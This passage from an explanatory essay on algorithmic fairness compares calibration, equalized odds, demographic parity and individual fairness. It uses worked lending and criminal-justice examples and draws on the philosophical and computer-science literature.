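| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

The scores are not calibrated by age. Among drivers with a score of 5%, the old are safer than the young, but among those with a score of 10%, the old are more dangerous. These differences cancel out on average, because both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an average risk of 3.75%. Eva concludes that the scores are fair to young and old.

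Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disagrees. In Hu's example, an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a more dangerous young driver. Old drivers with bad credit get scores that are too low for their risk, but that doesn't make her score fair. The scores are also unfair to young drivers, because bad credit doubles their scores but has nothing to do with their risk. Hu is right about this case, at least if we owe fairness to individuals rather than to group averages.

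### A crude score can be calibrated

A lender can also satisfy calibration using very little information about each applicant. Redlining, now illegal in the United States, is the practice of refusing people loans because of the neighbourhood they live in. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, who mostly live in areas with high default rates. The bank bases its scores only on the applicant's ZIP code. Because Black and white applicants within each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank can still use them to refuse nearly every Black applicant.

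The lender could have produced every number in its table by looking only at addresses. Suppose that 750 people in group A and 250 in group B live in Eastside, where 60% of applicants would default, and everyone else lives in Westside, where 20% would. The lender would then score Eastside applicants at 60% and Westside applicants at 20%.

Suppose also that credit histories would show that a fifth of the Eastside applicants have only a 20% chance of default, while the rest have a 70% chance. The lower-risk fifth consists of 150 people in group A and 50 in group B. They are as good a risk as the Westside applicants who get loans, but the lender refuses them because it has not looked at their histories. A score that used the histories would be calibrated in both groups, but the score that ignores them is too, so calibration gives the lender no reason to prefer the score that uses them.

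This practice loses the lender money, so a lender that cared only about profit would not do it on purpose. But it might do it by accident if whoever built the model left out useful information.

An even cruder score gives everyone their group's base rate. Stewart notes that this score is calibrated too. Everyone in group A would get 50% and everyone in group B 30%. If the lender breaks even at a one-in-three chance of default, it will refuse every applicant in group A and none in group B.

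Hedden can reply that, in his view, calibration may be necessary for fairness but is probably not sufficient. Fairness may also require that a model not use group membership or proxies for it, which would rule out both of these lenders. But he recognises that this requirement can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, and we know only that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. Only scores that depend on the room are then calibrated, and Hedden would be inclined to use them.

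These lenders wrongly ignored information that would have distinguished good borrowers from bad ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks alike. Scores made this way will usually be calibrated, but Corbett-Davies and Goel consider calibration a by-product rather than the reason to use the scores.

### Which groups?

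Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not others. Stewart gives an example with seven people. Suppose the score estimates each person's chance of repaying a loan, and six of the seven have a score of two-thirds. The table shows how many of those six repay.

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Women | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
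| Total | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

The score is exactly right for Black people, white people, men and women, but too low for Black women, all of whom repay. One person is too few for a reliable statistic, but the pattern would be the same if each person were replaced by a thousand people.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for disadvantages that arise from such combinations. One of her examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid people off by seniority. The court let them claim discrimination by race or by sex, but not by a combination of the two.

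One remedy is to check calibration for combinations of groups. If a score is calibrated for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, then it is also calibrated for each race and each sex. But people also differ in age, disability, religion and much else, and we can't demand calibration for every possible group, because a single person is a group of one. If she is going to default, her group's default rate is 100%, so a calibrated score for her has to be 100%. Only perfect prediction is calibrated for every possible group. Stewart shows that allowing a margin of error hardly helps, because scores that are within ten points of the truth for every group must also be that close for every person.

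Hu argues against the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for every group. In her example, a score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a white woman of 20, has a score of 8. Among people with that score, 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds have the outcome, but the figure is 67.5% for women and 70% for white 20-year-old women. Which of these is the chance that Emily has the outcome? Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have argued about it since the nineteenth century. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right way to group her, which would imply that learning her age or sex should not change our estimate.

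Solving the problem of which group each person belongs in would not help calibration's defenders either. If we knew the right group for each person, we could look up that group's rate and would not need to ask whether the scores were calibrated.

One might answer that calibration is a guarantee about groups, not about Emily. Hu finds little comfort in this, because nobody is an average woman or an average white person. Hedden answers that calibration protects people from being treated unfairly because they belong to a particular group. Hu replies that a statistic can't show which of a person's many groups accounts for an error in her score. She adds that base rate tracking has the same weakness, since it assumes that a racial group's default rate is informative about each of its members.

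Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration by race makes Emily's score mean the same as another person's, but it doesn't refute a more modest version of the practical argument. If a judge knows that a score overstates women's risk, she has a reason to treat equal scores unequally. Calibrating the score by sex would remove that reason, though not every such reason. Hu leaves open that calibration may be justified in some other way, such as a check that helps people find problems.

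Real models go wrong in this way. *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023) describes models trained to predict which schools in Los Angeles and Houston would reach a certain average on the ACT, a college admissions test. On new data, the average prediction was within about 4% of the truth in each city. Yet the predictions were badly off in many of the most populous ZIP codes.

### Calibration for many groups at once

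Multicalibration is a compromise between checking a few groups and checking all of them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines it as approximate calibration for every group in a large collection chosen beforehand. The groups can overlap and need not involve race or sex. A collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four facts about a person, provided the group is not too small.

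Their method repeatedly corrects an existing score. An algorithm searches the collection for a group in which people with roughly the same score have the outcome more or less often than the score implies. It moves those people's scores towards the correct figure and searches again, until it finds no group with an error above the chosen tolerance. In the redlining example, it would find that Eastside applicants with good credit histories have a score of 60% but default only 20% of the time. It would lower their scores, so the lender could no longer hide them among the bad borrowers. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) uses the term "algorithmic stereotyping" for the fault this corrects, which is giving everyone in a group a similar prediction however different they are.

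Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make any model multicalibrated with essentially no loss of accuracy, whereas many other fairness measures make predictions less accurate.

The method can only find groups that are identifiable from the data. If the lender never collected credit histories, it cannot pick out the safe applicants in Eastside. Somebody also has to choose the collection of groups to search, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that groups left out of it may still be overlooked. A richer collection gives more protection but can take far more computing to search. Biased records are a separate problem, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set aside. If the lender's records exaggerate how often people in group A default, a multicalibrated score will reproduce the exaggeration.

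Hu thinks multicalibration makes progress only to the extent that it comes close to solving the reference class problem, since any imperfect model is still miscalibrated for some groups. Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic. They argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for a single individual. This may be enough for a lender with thousands of applicants, but Emily still can't be sure that her score is right for her.

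Multicalibration doesn't equalise error rates either, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with an example. A year in advance, a forecaster gives a rainy city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and a dry city a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were calibrated. The mayor of the rainy city complains that her two sunny days were as sunny as anyone's, but the forecast gave them a much higher chance of rain and kept tourists away. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues answer that nobody could have told her sunny days from her rainy ones a year ahead. That is a good answer for a forecaster who used all the available information, which the redlining lender did not.

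## Should mistakes fall equally on every group?

Good borrowers in group A have a complaint much like the mayor's, because the lender refuses them about four times as often as good borrowers in group B. Supporters of equal error rates think this is unfair even if the lender has used all the information it can get. In their view, everyone who would repay has the same claim to a loan and should therefore run the same risk of being wrongly refused. Likewise, defendants who would not reoffend should all run the same risk of being jailed before trial.

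Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, state the idea more generally, as the principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal prospects. If unequal outcomes in lending are justified by whether a person would repay, we should want equal error rates. But if they are justified by the person's risk, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, a lender who treats equal scores equally is already being fair.

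### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) turned the demand into two conditions. Equalized odds requires the rates of both kinds of error to match across groups. Equal opportunity is weaker and applies only to people who would have the good outcome. People who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but defaulters in one group may get loans more often than defaulters in another. Since a flag here means a predicted default, equal opportunity requires only the false positive rates to match.

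A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions, which Hardt and colleagues see as an advantage because a lender can come closer to fairness by predicting better. They also argue that the conditions give the lender a reason to improve its predictions. A lender that cares only about profit may not bother to collect better data on a small group that its model predicts badly, so good borrowers in that group suffer from the model's errors. Under equalized odds, the lender can do no better with any group than with the one it predicts worst. Its poor predictions for that group then reduce its own profit, and it can improve them by collecting better data.

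### Adjusting a finished model

A lender can meet either condition without rebuilding its model. Hardt and colleagues propose a form of post-processing that changes how the lender turns scores into decisions without changing the scores. The method requires each applicant's score and group, along with past default rates for each group at each score.

A lender can usually achieve equal opportunity by setting a separate threshold for each group. One threshold per group can seldom match both error rates, as equalized odds requires, so the lender may need two for a group. It then refuses everyone above the upper threshold, lends to everyone below the lower one, and decides by lottery in between. If the original scores are as accurate as the data allow, no other method of meeting the condition does better.

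Our lender has only two scores, so it has to rely on lotteries alone. In group A, it refuses 25 out of every 33 high scorers, chosen at random, and lends to everyone else. In group B, it refuses all the high scorers and 4 out of every 11 low scorers. The table shows the results, rounded to whole people.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused | 300 | 227 | 100 | 318 |
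| Defaulters given loans | 50 | 159 | 150 | 95 |
| False positive rate | 60% | 45% | 14% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 32% | 50% | 32% |
| Refused applicants who would default | 60% | 60% | 60% | 39% |

Equalized odds now holds, but total errors rise from 600 to 800. The lender refuses about 545 good borrowers instead of 400 and lends to about 255 defaulters instead of 200. An applicant in group B with a 20% chance of default may lose the draw for a loan, while an applicant in group A with a 60% chance of default gets one.

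That is no fewer errors than lending to everyone, which also satisfies equalized odds. The result is this poor because the score has only two levels. With a finer score, the lender could refuse the riskiest people in group A instead of choosing at random among 750 people with the same score. But if a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, the adjusted rule still makes a small profit, while lending to everyone loses money.

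Equal opportunity gives the lender more freedom. It could keep its decisions for group B unchanged and refuse only 5 out of every 21 high scorers in group A, which would bring the false positive rate in A down to 14%. Total errors would be about 714. But most of the new loans would go to defaulters, and at the same two-to-one cost the lender would lose money overall. Its most profitable way to comply is to keep its decisions for group A unchanged and refuse 8 out of every 15 low scorers in group B, until the false positive rate there is 60% too. Nobody in group A is better off. Philosophers call this levelling down, an old objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

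These figures also complicate the argument about who bears the burden of poor information. Under the adjusted rule, the lender earns less, but an extra 218 good borrowers in group B are also refused loans. Better information would help everyone more. Suppose the lender had been scoring people by address, as in the redlining example, and now looked at the credit histories of its Eastside applicants. It could lend to the 200 safe ones, and total errors would fall from 600 to 480. The false positive rates would still be unequal, at 36% in group A and 9% in group B, but both would be lower. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting a model's decisions only when better data are no longer an option.

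### How risk is spread within a group

The main objection to equalized odds, which Hedden's coin example also illustrates, is that error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the lender treats people. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of default. Two towns, North and South, each have 200 applicants, of whom 60 would default. In North, 100 people have a 10% chance of default and 100 have a 50% chance. In South, 100 have a 25% chance and 100 have a 35% chance.

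The lender refuses 100 people in each town. Of those, 50 in North and 65 in South would have repaid. Each town has 140 good borrowers, so the false positive rate is 36% in North and 46% in South. The rates differ even though the lender uses one threshold for everybody, its estimates are correct, and the base rates are equal. This happens because the people it refuses in South are only just over the threshold, so more of them would have repaid.

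To find out whether a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, we need to look at people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. An error rate also counts people far from the margin, and the share of such people varies from group to group for reasons unrelated to the lender's standard. This is called the problem of infra-marginality.

An error rate can change even when the decisions about existing applicants stay the same. Suppose 500 more people from group A apply to our original lender, all with spotless records and certain to repay. The lender gives them loans, and the false positive rate in group A falls from 60% to 30%. But it still refuses the same 300 good borrowers as before. If the 60% rate was an injustice to them, it is hard to see how approving other people's loans could have halved it.

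### Would anyone rather be in the other group?

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness* (2020) that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. One of his examples is a caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall. The organisers don't know anyone's height, so they exclude people with a long stride. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. The rule might still wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 shorter men and 20 of the 100 shorter women, giving false positive rates of 50% and 20%. The rule uses no information about sex, so unequal error rates don't show that a model has detected which group people belong to.

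Long says that the group with the higher base rate will always have the higher false positive rate under such a rule. This is usually true, but not always, because the false positive rate also depends on how risk is spread within each group. If everyone in the higher-risk group were either certain to default or certain to repay, a lender would make no mistakes about them.

His central argument concerns a student called Filbert. A teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 A papers and 10 B papers, and section 2 has 10 A papers and 20 B papers. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in section 2, four of them wrongly, so 20% of the Bs she gives in each section are mistakes. But 10% of the A papers in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

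Filbert wrote an A paper in section 2 and got a B. He can complain about the mistake, but Long thinks he has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded him the same way there. If a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint based on it, and the inequality is not unfair to the group. It would also be odd to equalise the rates, since the teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1 simply because section 2 had more B papers.

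Long suggests that equal false positive rates appeal to us because we confuse risk with a lottery. If the organisers knew who was under six feet but had too few places, they should give each of those people the same chance. But the organisers don't know who is under six feet, and a lender doesn't know who will repay, so both have to decide from the evidence they have.

Whether Filbert has a reason to switch sections depends on what else would change if he did. If a teacher reads every paper the same way but misses 40% of the A papers in section 2 and 10% in the other section, the A papers in section 2 are probably harder to recognise. Filbert would then gain nothing by moving with the same paper. But race and class, unlike course sections, affect what evidence people have to show. If a good borrower in group A had grown up in group B, she might well have had a higher income, a better address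 and a low score, so she has a reason to wish she belonged to group B.

The philosopher David Gray Grant calls her problem "evidentiary unfairness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan have trouble distinguishing themselves from those who would not. This seems to me the best reason to care about error rates, though Long could answer that the unfairness began before she applied.

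Grant also defends a revised version of equalized odds that avoids the problem raised by the coin example. In his version, a decision is mistaken only if it is wrong about the person's actual risk, so a coin marked 75% that lands tails doesn't count as a mistake. The predictor that reads every label correctly makes no mistakes in either room. A lender is mistaken, however, if it refuses a low-risk applicant because she lives in Eastside. This is a better account of what went wrong for her, but nobody can observe a person's actual risk, so it is hard to check whether a lender complies.

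### A hiring committee

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, defends equal error rates by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from getting experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A committee reads the applications and correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, among both men and women.

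Both error rates are 10% for men and for women. But the committee judges 194 men qualified, and 162 of them (84%) are. It judges 66 women qualified, and only 18 of them (27%) are. If we treat its verdicts as scores, they are badly miscalibrated. Some researchers test employers for bias by sending identical applications under men's and women's names. Yet they would find nothing wrong with this committee, and most of us would agree with them.

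Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we can't accept this verdict on the committee, hold courts to the same standard as employers, and also insist that risk scores used in sentencing be calibrated. He gives up the demand for calibration and uses Filbert's case to argue against it. An unqualified man would have had the same 10% chance of approval as an unqualified woman, so he has no reason to wish he were one, even if he might complain that the women the committee approves are more often unqualified than the men it approves. If this argument counts against requiring equal false positive rates, it also counts against requiring calibration.

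He considers several differences between the committee and a court using COMPAS, but isn't convinced that any of them matter. The differences are that a machine makes the court's prediction, that jail is a harm and a job is a benefit, that applicants supply evidence about themselves, and that courts belong to the state. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the cases differ in a way that matters.

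Perhaps more importantly, the committee is trying to detect something that is already true of an applicant, while a lender is trying to predict a future event from its causes, such as a low income. A qualified woman's application looks like a qualified man's, so reading all applications the same way produces equal error rates. If people with the same income default equally often in both groups, treating equal incomes alike produces calibrated scores. Both procedures are even-handed, but they satisfy different statistical criteria.

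Hardt and colleagues describe two cases that differ in much this way. In the first, applicants' financial records reflect whether they will repay and are otherwise unrelated to their group. A model that used only the records would satisfy equalized odds, but a more accurate one also uses the language that applicants speak at home, which reveals their group. In the second case, income alone determines the risk of default, and the most accurate model uses only income. The model that uses language looks like profiling, while the one that uses only income does not. Yet both violate equalized odds, and they can produce exactly the same figures for groups, scores and outcomes, so no test that uses only those figures can distinguish them.

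*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also concludes that statistics are not enough. It defends a principle that takes causes into account when distributing the risk of error, partly because a simpler principle gives the wrong answer when the evidence is an effect of the protected attribute.

In the committee example, past discrimination has left nine times as many qualified men as qualified women, and a committee with equal error rates will carry that difference into its decisions. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* warns that equalized odds is liable to miss this sort of unfairness, where the protected attribute has affected people's qualifications.

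### Unequal errors as a warning sign

Several writers accept that unequal error rates are not always unfair but still think they matter. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) looks at the ratio between the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which reflects how we weigh the two mistakes. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security weighs the mistakes the other way, since searching a harmless passenger is far less serious than missing a terrorist.

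A court would be discriminating if it convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. Hellman argues that deliberately balancing the two errors differently by race would be wrong in the same way. Our lender seems to do something similar, because the ratio of one error to the other is six to one in group A and two to seven in group B.

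But Hellman recognises that this appearance can mislead. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, we would hope that a far larger share went free than if they had arrested only strong suspects. The ratio of errors would change although the standard of proof had not. She concludes that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but are not unfair in themselves. They show how a difference in base rates affects people, which gives us a reason to check whether the data are accurate and whether they reflect past injustice. Fleisher, in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, takes the same view of statistical fairness criteria in general. Hardt and colleagues similarly offer their own conditions as a way to find problems that need investigation.

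Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to another, whatever the outcomes for each group. If a lender refuses people in group A at a 30% risk and people in group B only at 50%, its thresholds show that it minds a mistaken refusal less when the person is in group A. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Babic and Johnson King treat unequal error ratios as initial evidence of unequal care. Our lender could rebut that evidence by pointing out that it uses a single threshold for both groups. But if most of the good borrowers it refused were in group A, it would have a harder time explaining why it never looked at the credit histories.

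Seth Lazar and Jake Stone (2023) address such neglect in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. They hold that a model is unjust if its developers could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. The lender that scores people by address misjudges 350 people in group A and 250 in group B. With credit histories, it would misjudge 260 and 220. If group A is disadvantaged, the address-based model is unjust, because the lender could improve it for both groups. Lazar and Stone leave open how large a loss to the advantaged group would be disproportionate.

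Lazar and Stone's principle deals with infra-marginality better than equalized odds does. They think a model's worse performance for one group is less unjust if it results only from an innocent fact about how risk is distributed, and more unjust if it results from developers treating the advantaged group as the norm. They give the example of face-monitoring software, which can fail on darker skin partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the standard.

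Lazar and Stone agree with Hedden that there is no injustice in his coin example, where nothing is at stake and neither room has a history of disadvantage. But they argue that the example doesn't settle what fairness requires in an unjust society, because it leaves out the conditions that make unequal performance objectionable. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the example shows that error rates never matter. It doesn't show that fairness generally requires equalized odds, and Lazar and Stone don't claim that it does.

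### When a flag leads to help

A false positive harms people only if the decision that follows is bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical case in which officials use COMPAS to choose who gets beneficial services. A higher false positive rate for Black people would then mean more of them got help they did not strictly need, which hardly seems unfair to them.

Long uses a similar example to argue against equal false positive rates. Suppose officials give cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest. To equalise the false positive rates, they would have to set a higher bar for Black defendants, and some would go without money that equally risky white defendants received. A supporter of equal error rates could reply that we should equalise the false negative rates instead, since the people with a claim to the money are those who would in fact be rearrested. This too would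 mean a higher bar for Black defendants or a lower one for white defendants, because COMPAS misses a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

Long accepts different thresholds when mistakes do more harm in one group than in another. He sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher risk threshold for detaining Black defendants. This reason would apply even if the base rates were equal.

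The false positive rate can also affect how much harm each mistake does. Jailing one harmless person is bad for that person's family, but jailing a large share of a neighbourhood's harmless residents may damage the whole neighbourhood. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) describes how heavier policing exposes residents of minority neighbourhoods to stops, searches, arrests and shootings even if they had nothing to do with the crimes there. On Long's account, such effects can justify a higher threshold for detaining people from an affected neighbourhood. The right threshold depends on the size of the harm, and there is no reason to expect it to make the error rates equal.

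## Should every group get the same share, or should similar people be treated alike?

Calibration and equalized odds both compare a lender's scores or decisions with whether borrowers later repay. Demographic parity requires only that the lender refuse each group at the same rate, and individual fairness requires only that it treat similar people similarly. These last two requirements seem to conflict because, when the groups' scores differ, the lender can usually equalise refusal rates only by treating some similar people differently.

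### Refusing the same share

Our lender refuses 750 people in group A and 250 in group B. Suppose it instead refuses 500 in each group, starting with the highest scores and drawing lots among people with the same score. It now lends to 250 people in group A who each have a 60% chance of default, and refuses 250 people in group B who each have a 20% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 500 | 500 |
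| Refused applicants who would default | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 200 | 300 |
| Loans that end in default | 200 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 43% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 33% |

The lender still makes 1,000 loans, but 300 end in default instead of 200. Its decisions also no longer satisfy predictive parity, since 60% of the people it refuses in group A would default, compared with only 40% in group B. The two groups' error rates happen to be much closer than they were.

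One reason to accept these results is that the recorded outcome may be wrong. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines a bank whose clerks give men more time to repay than women. The bank's records will then make women look like worse borrowers than men who behaved the same way. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives a similar example, in which police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Demographic parity doesn't use the recorded outcome, so errors in the records can't affect whether the shares are equal. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when flawed measurement has made the outcome untrustworthy.

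Another argument concerns access to opportunity. The measure that Hardt and colleagues named "equal opportunity" protects only people who would repay under current conditions, and it doesn't account for why fewer people in group A would. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that demographic parity is a better fit for the fuller idea of equal opportunity, because we would expect equal shares if opportunities really were equal. But a lender can equalize shares without equalizing opportunities, since approving half of group A doesn't give its members the schooling or savings they lacked.

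Demographic parity can also be a way to repair past exclusion. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a college that wants to be a social equaliser and so admits applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. The college can do this without believing that its records are wrong.

The obvious objection to equal shares is that groups sometimes differ. Binns's earlier paper, *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (2017), points out that if men reoffend more often than women, equalising the shares could keep women in prison longer even though they are less dangerous. In our example, group B is worse off, and group A gains less than it seems to, because 150 of the 250 extra people in group A who get loans default. Defaulting can leave a borrower worse off than being refused.

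A decision-maker can also give groups equal shares while choosing carelessly or maliciously within one group. Suppose our lender still refuses 500 people in group A, including all 250 low scorers. Its 500 borrowers in group A are then all high scorers, and 300 of them default. In group B, it lends to 500 low scorers, and 100 of them default. Demographic parity holds, but the lender now has figures that seem to justify never lending to group A again. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They report that something similar apparently happens in hiring, where some firms make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

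Friedler and colleagues reply that we would detect the discrimination in hiring if we looked at who gets the job instead of who gets an interview. That works for interviews, but our lender's refusals are already final. An auditor would have to look at whom it refused within each group, and demographic parity doesn't require that. This is a strong objection to treating demographic parity as sufficient for fairness, but not to requiring it of a lender that also chooses carefully.

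### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness partly because of such cases. Their condition is

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are any two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them on a measure of similarity designed for the task. This distance can run from 0, for people who are alike in every relevant way, to 1. Mx stands for the chances that the decision rule M gives person x, such as a 30% chance of refusal and a 70% chance of a loan. D is the distance between two people's chances, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference in their chances of refusal. The formula means that two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between the two people.

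The condition involves chances because a sharp threshold gives some very similar people opposite decisions. If a lender refuses everyone above a one-in-three risk, an applicant at 33% gets a loan and one at 34% does not. Friedler and colleagues prove that any rule that answers only yes or no, and gives both answers, will treat some very similar people differently. A lottery can avoid this by letting the chance of refusal rise gradually with risk.

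Individual fairness only limits how differently people may be treated, so a lender that rejects every applicant satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker choose whichever rule within that limit best serves its own purposes.

The results depend heavily on how we measure similarity. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their risk. Our high and low scorers are then 0.4 apart, so their chances of refusal may differ by at most 40 percentage points. The lender's original rule breaks this condition because it refuses every high scorer and no low scorer. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, the most profitable rule that meets the condition still refuses every high scorer but also refuses 60% of the low scorers by lottery, which helps no applicant. If we instead set the distance between high and low scorers to 1, the maximum, the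 original rule is individually fair.

Dwork and colleagues also showed that individual fairness guarantees approximate demographic parity only when the groups are already much alike on the chosen measure. The largest gap in refusal rates that an individually fair rule can produce is the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance we would have to move people in group A to give it the same mix of high and low scorers as group B. Here, that means turning half of group A from high scorers into low scorers. If the two kinds of applicant are 1 apart, the earthmover distance is 0.5, which allows the original gap of 50 percentage points. If they are 0.4 apart, the distance is 0.2, and the gap can be no more than 20 points.

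### Who decides what counts as similar?

Individual fairness can rule out the redlining that calibration missed. If similarity depends on risk as shown by credit histories, the safe Eastside applicants the lender refuses count as identical to the Westside applicants it lends to, so both must have the same chance of a loan. But if similarity depends on address, the two groups count as very different, and the refusals don't violate individual fairness.

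Most of us would choose the histories over the address, but other cases are harder. Binns considers two college applicants with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in her second language. We could call them equal, or we could think her the stronger applicant because she had to overcome a language barrier. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the most talented students in the majority go into finance. An employer that treats all finance graduates alike will hire the wrong people from the minority.

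Dwork and colleagues thought that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. They admitted that justifying the assumption that such a measure would be available was one of the most challenging parts of their approach. Fifteen years later, this difficulty still limits the use of individual fairness, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) and *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

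Olson and colleagues propose learning the similarity measure from experts, who answer questions such as whether one patient's X-ray looks more like a second patient's or a third's. People often find this easier than putting a number on similarity. An algorithm then looks for the weighting of the patients' features that best explains the answers, allowing for some mistakes. Olson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the result approaches the true measure as the number of people grows. One of these assumptions is that a single true measure lies behind the answers, which is reasonable for signs of pneumonia. But two admissions officers who disagree about the applicant with the second language are using different measures, rather than making random errors about a shared one.

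### Two beliefs about the data

Friedler and colleagues trace such disagreements to beliefs about how people's records relate to their actual qualities. A college may want to admit applicants with perseverance, but it can't observe perseverance directly, so it uses a survey score or school grades. One belief, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the records closely match the qualities that matter. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in those qualities, so any gap between their records is a distortion.

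Each belief supports a different method. If the records are accurate, people with similar records really are similar, so it is fair to treat them alike and unfair to force equal shares. If the groups are alike but the records make them look different, equal shares correct the distortion, while treating people with similar records alike carries it into the decisions.

The data can't show which belief is right, because the qualities in question are unobserved, but other evidence can help. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that some SAT verbal questions work differently for Black students, which suggests distortion. But the large studies discussed earlier found that the SAT predicts higher college grades for Black students than they earn. That finding isn't conclusive either, because college grades may also be distorted.

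Both beliefs may also be false. Suppose 40% of group A would really default but the records show 50%, while the 30% recorded for group B is correct. A lender that trusts its scores will be too harsh on group A, and one that gives both groups equal shares will ignore a real difference of ten points. Friedler and colleagues recognise this kind of case and count equal shares as discrimination against the group that does better.

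"We're all equal" can also mean either that the groups are equal now or that they would have been equal if they had lived under equal conditions. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) separate them in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, and the difference matters for the lender. If the records are wrong and group A is as reliable as group B, the extra borrowers in group A will repay more often than their scores suggest. But if poverty caused by past discrimination has really made group A riskier, 150 of the 250 will default, as the scores predict.

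### Desert, luck and opportunity

Theories of justice disagree about whether to correct for both kinds of inequality. If people should get what they deserve, a faulty record is clearly unjust, because it denies someone a reward they have earned as much as those who receive it. Hertweck and colleagues note that this argument doesn't apply to real differences in ability or behaviour, even when their causes are unjust.

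Luck egalitarianism holds that inequalities are unjust when they result from luck that people could not control, but not when they result from choices they are responsible for. Nobody chooses to have a distorted credit record or to grow up poor, so the theory gives a reason to correct for both. But luck and choice can be hard to separate. Someone who gives up a well-paid career to care for a relative has made a choice, but many people think she shouldn't end up much worse off because of it.

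The economist John Roemer proposed a way around this difficulty. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with four job applicants. Alice has five years of education and Anna three, while Ben has seven and Bob five. Alice and Bob have the same amount of education, but if women have had fewer chances to study, we might compare people by their rank within their own sex, which puts Alice level with Ben. Under Roemer's method, our lender would give the same chance to people who rank equally high in their own groups. It could do this by refusing the riskiest half of each group, which is the version of demographic parity we began with. This makes the large assumption that the whole difference between the groups is due to luck.

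The philosopher John Rawls instead took equal opportunity to mean that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) lists demographic parity and equalized odds among the measures that researchers have used to express his idea, but stresses that Rawls was concerned with chances to develop one's abilities from childhood onwards. His principle also applies only to positions in society, such as jobs. Equal shares of loans for adults are therefore at best a substitute for what he wanted.

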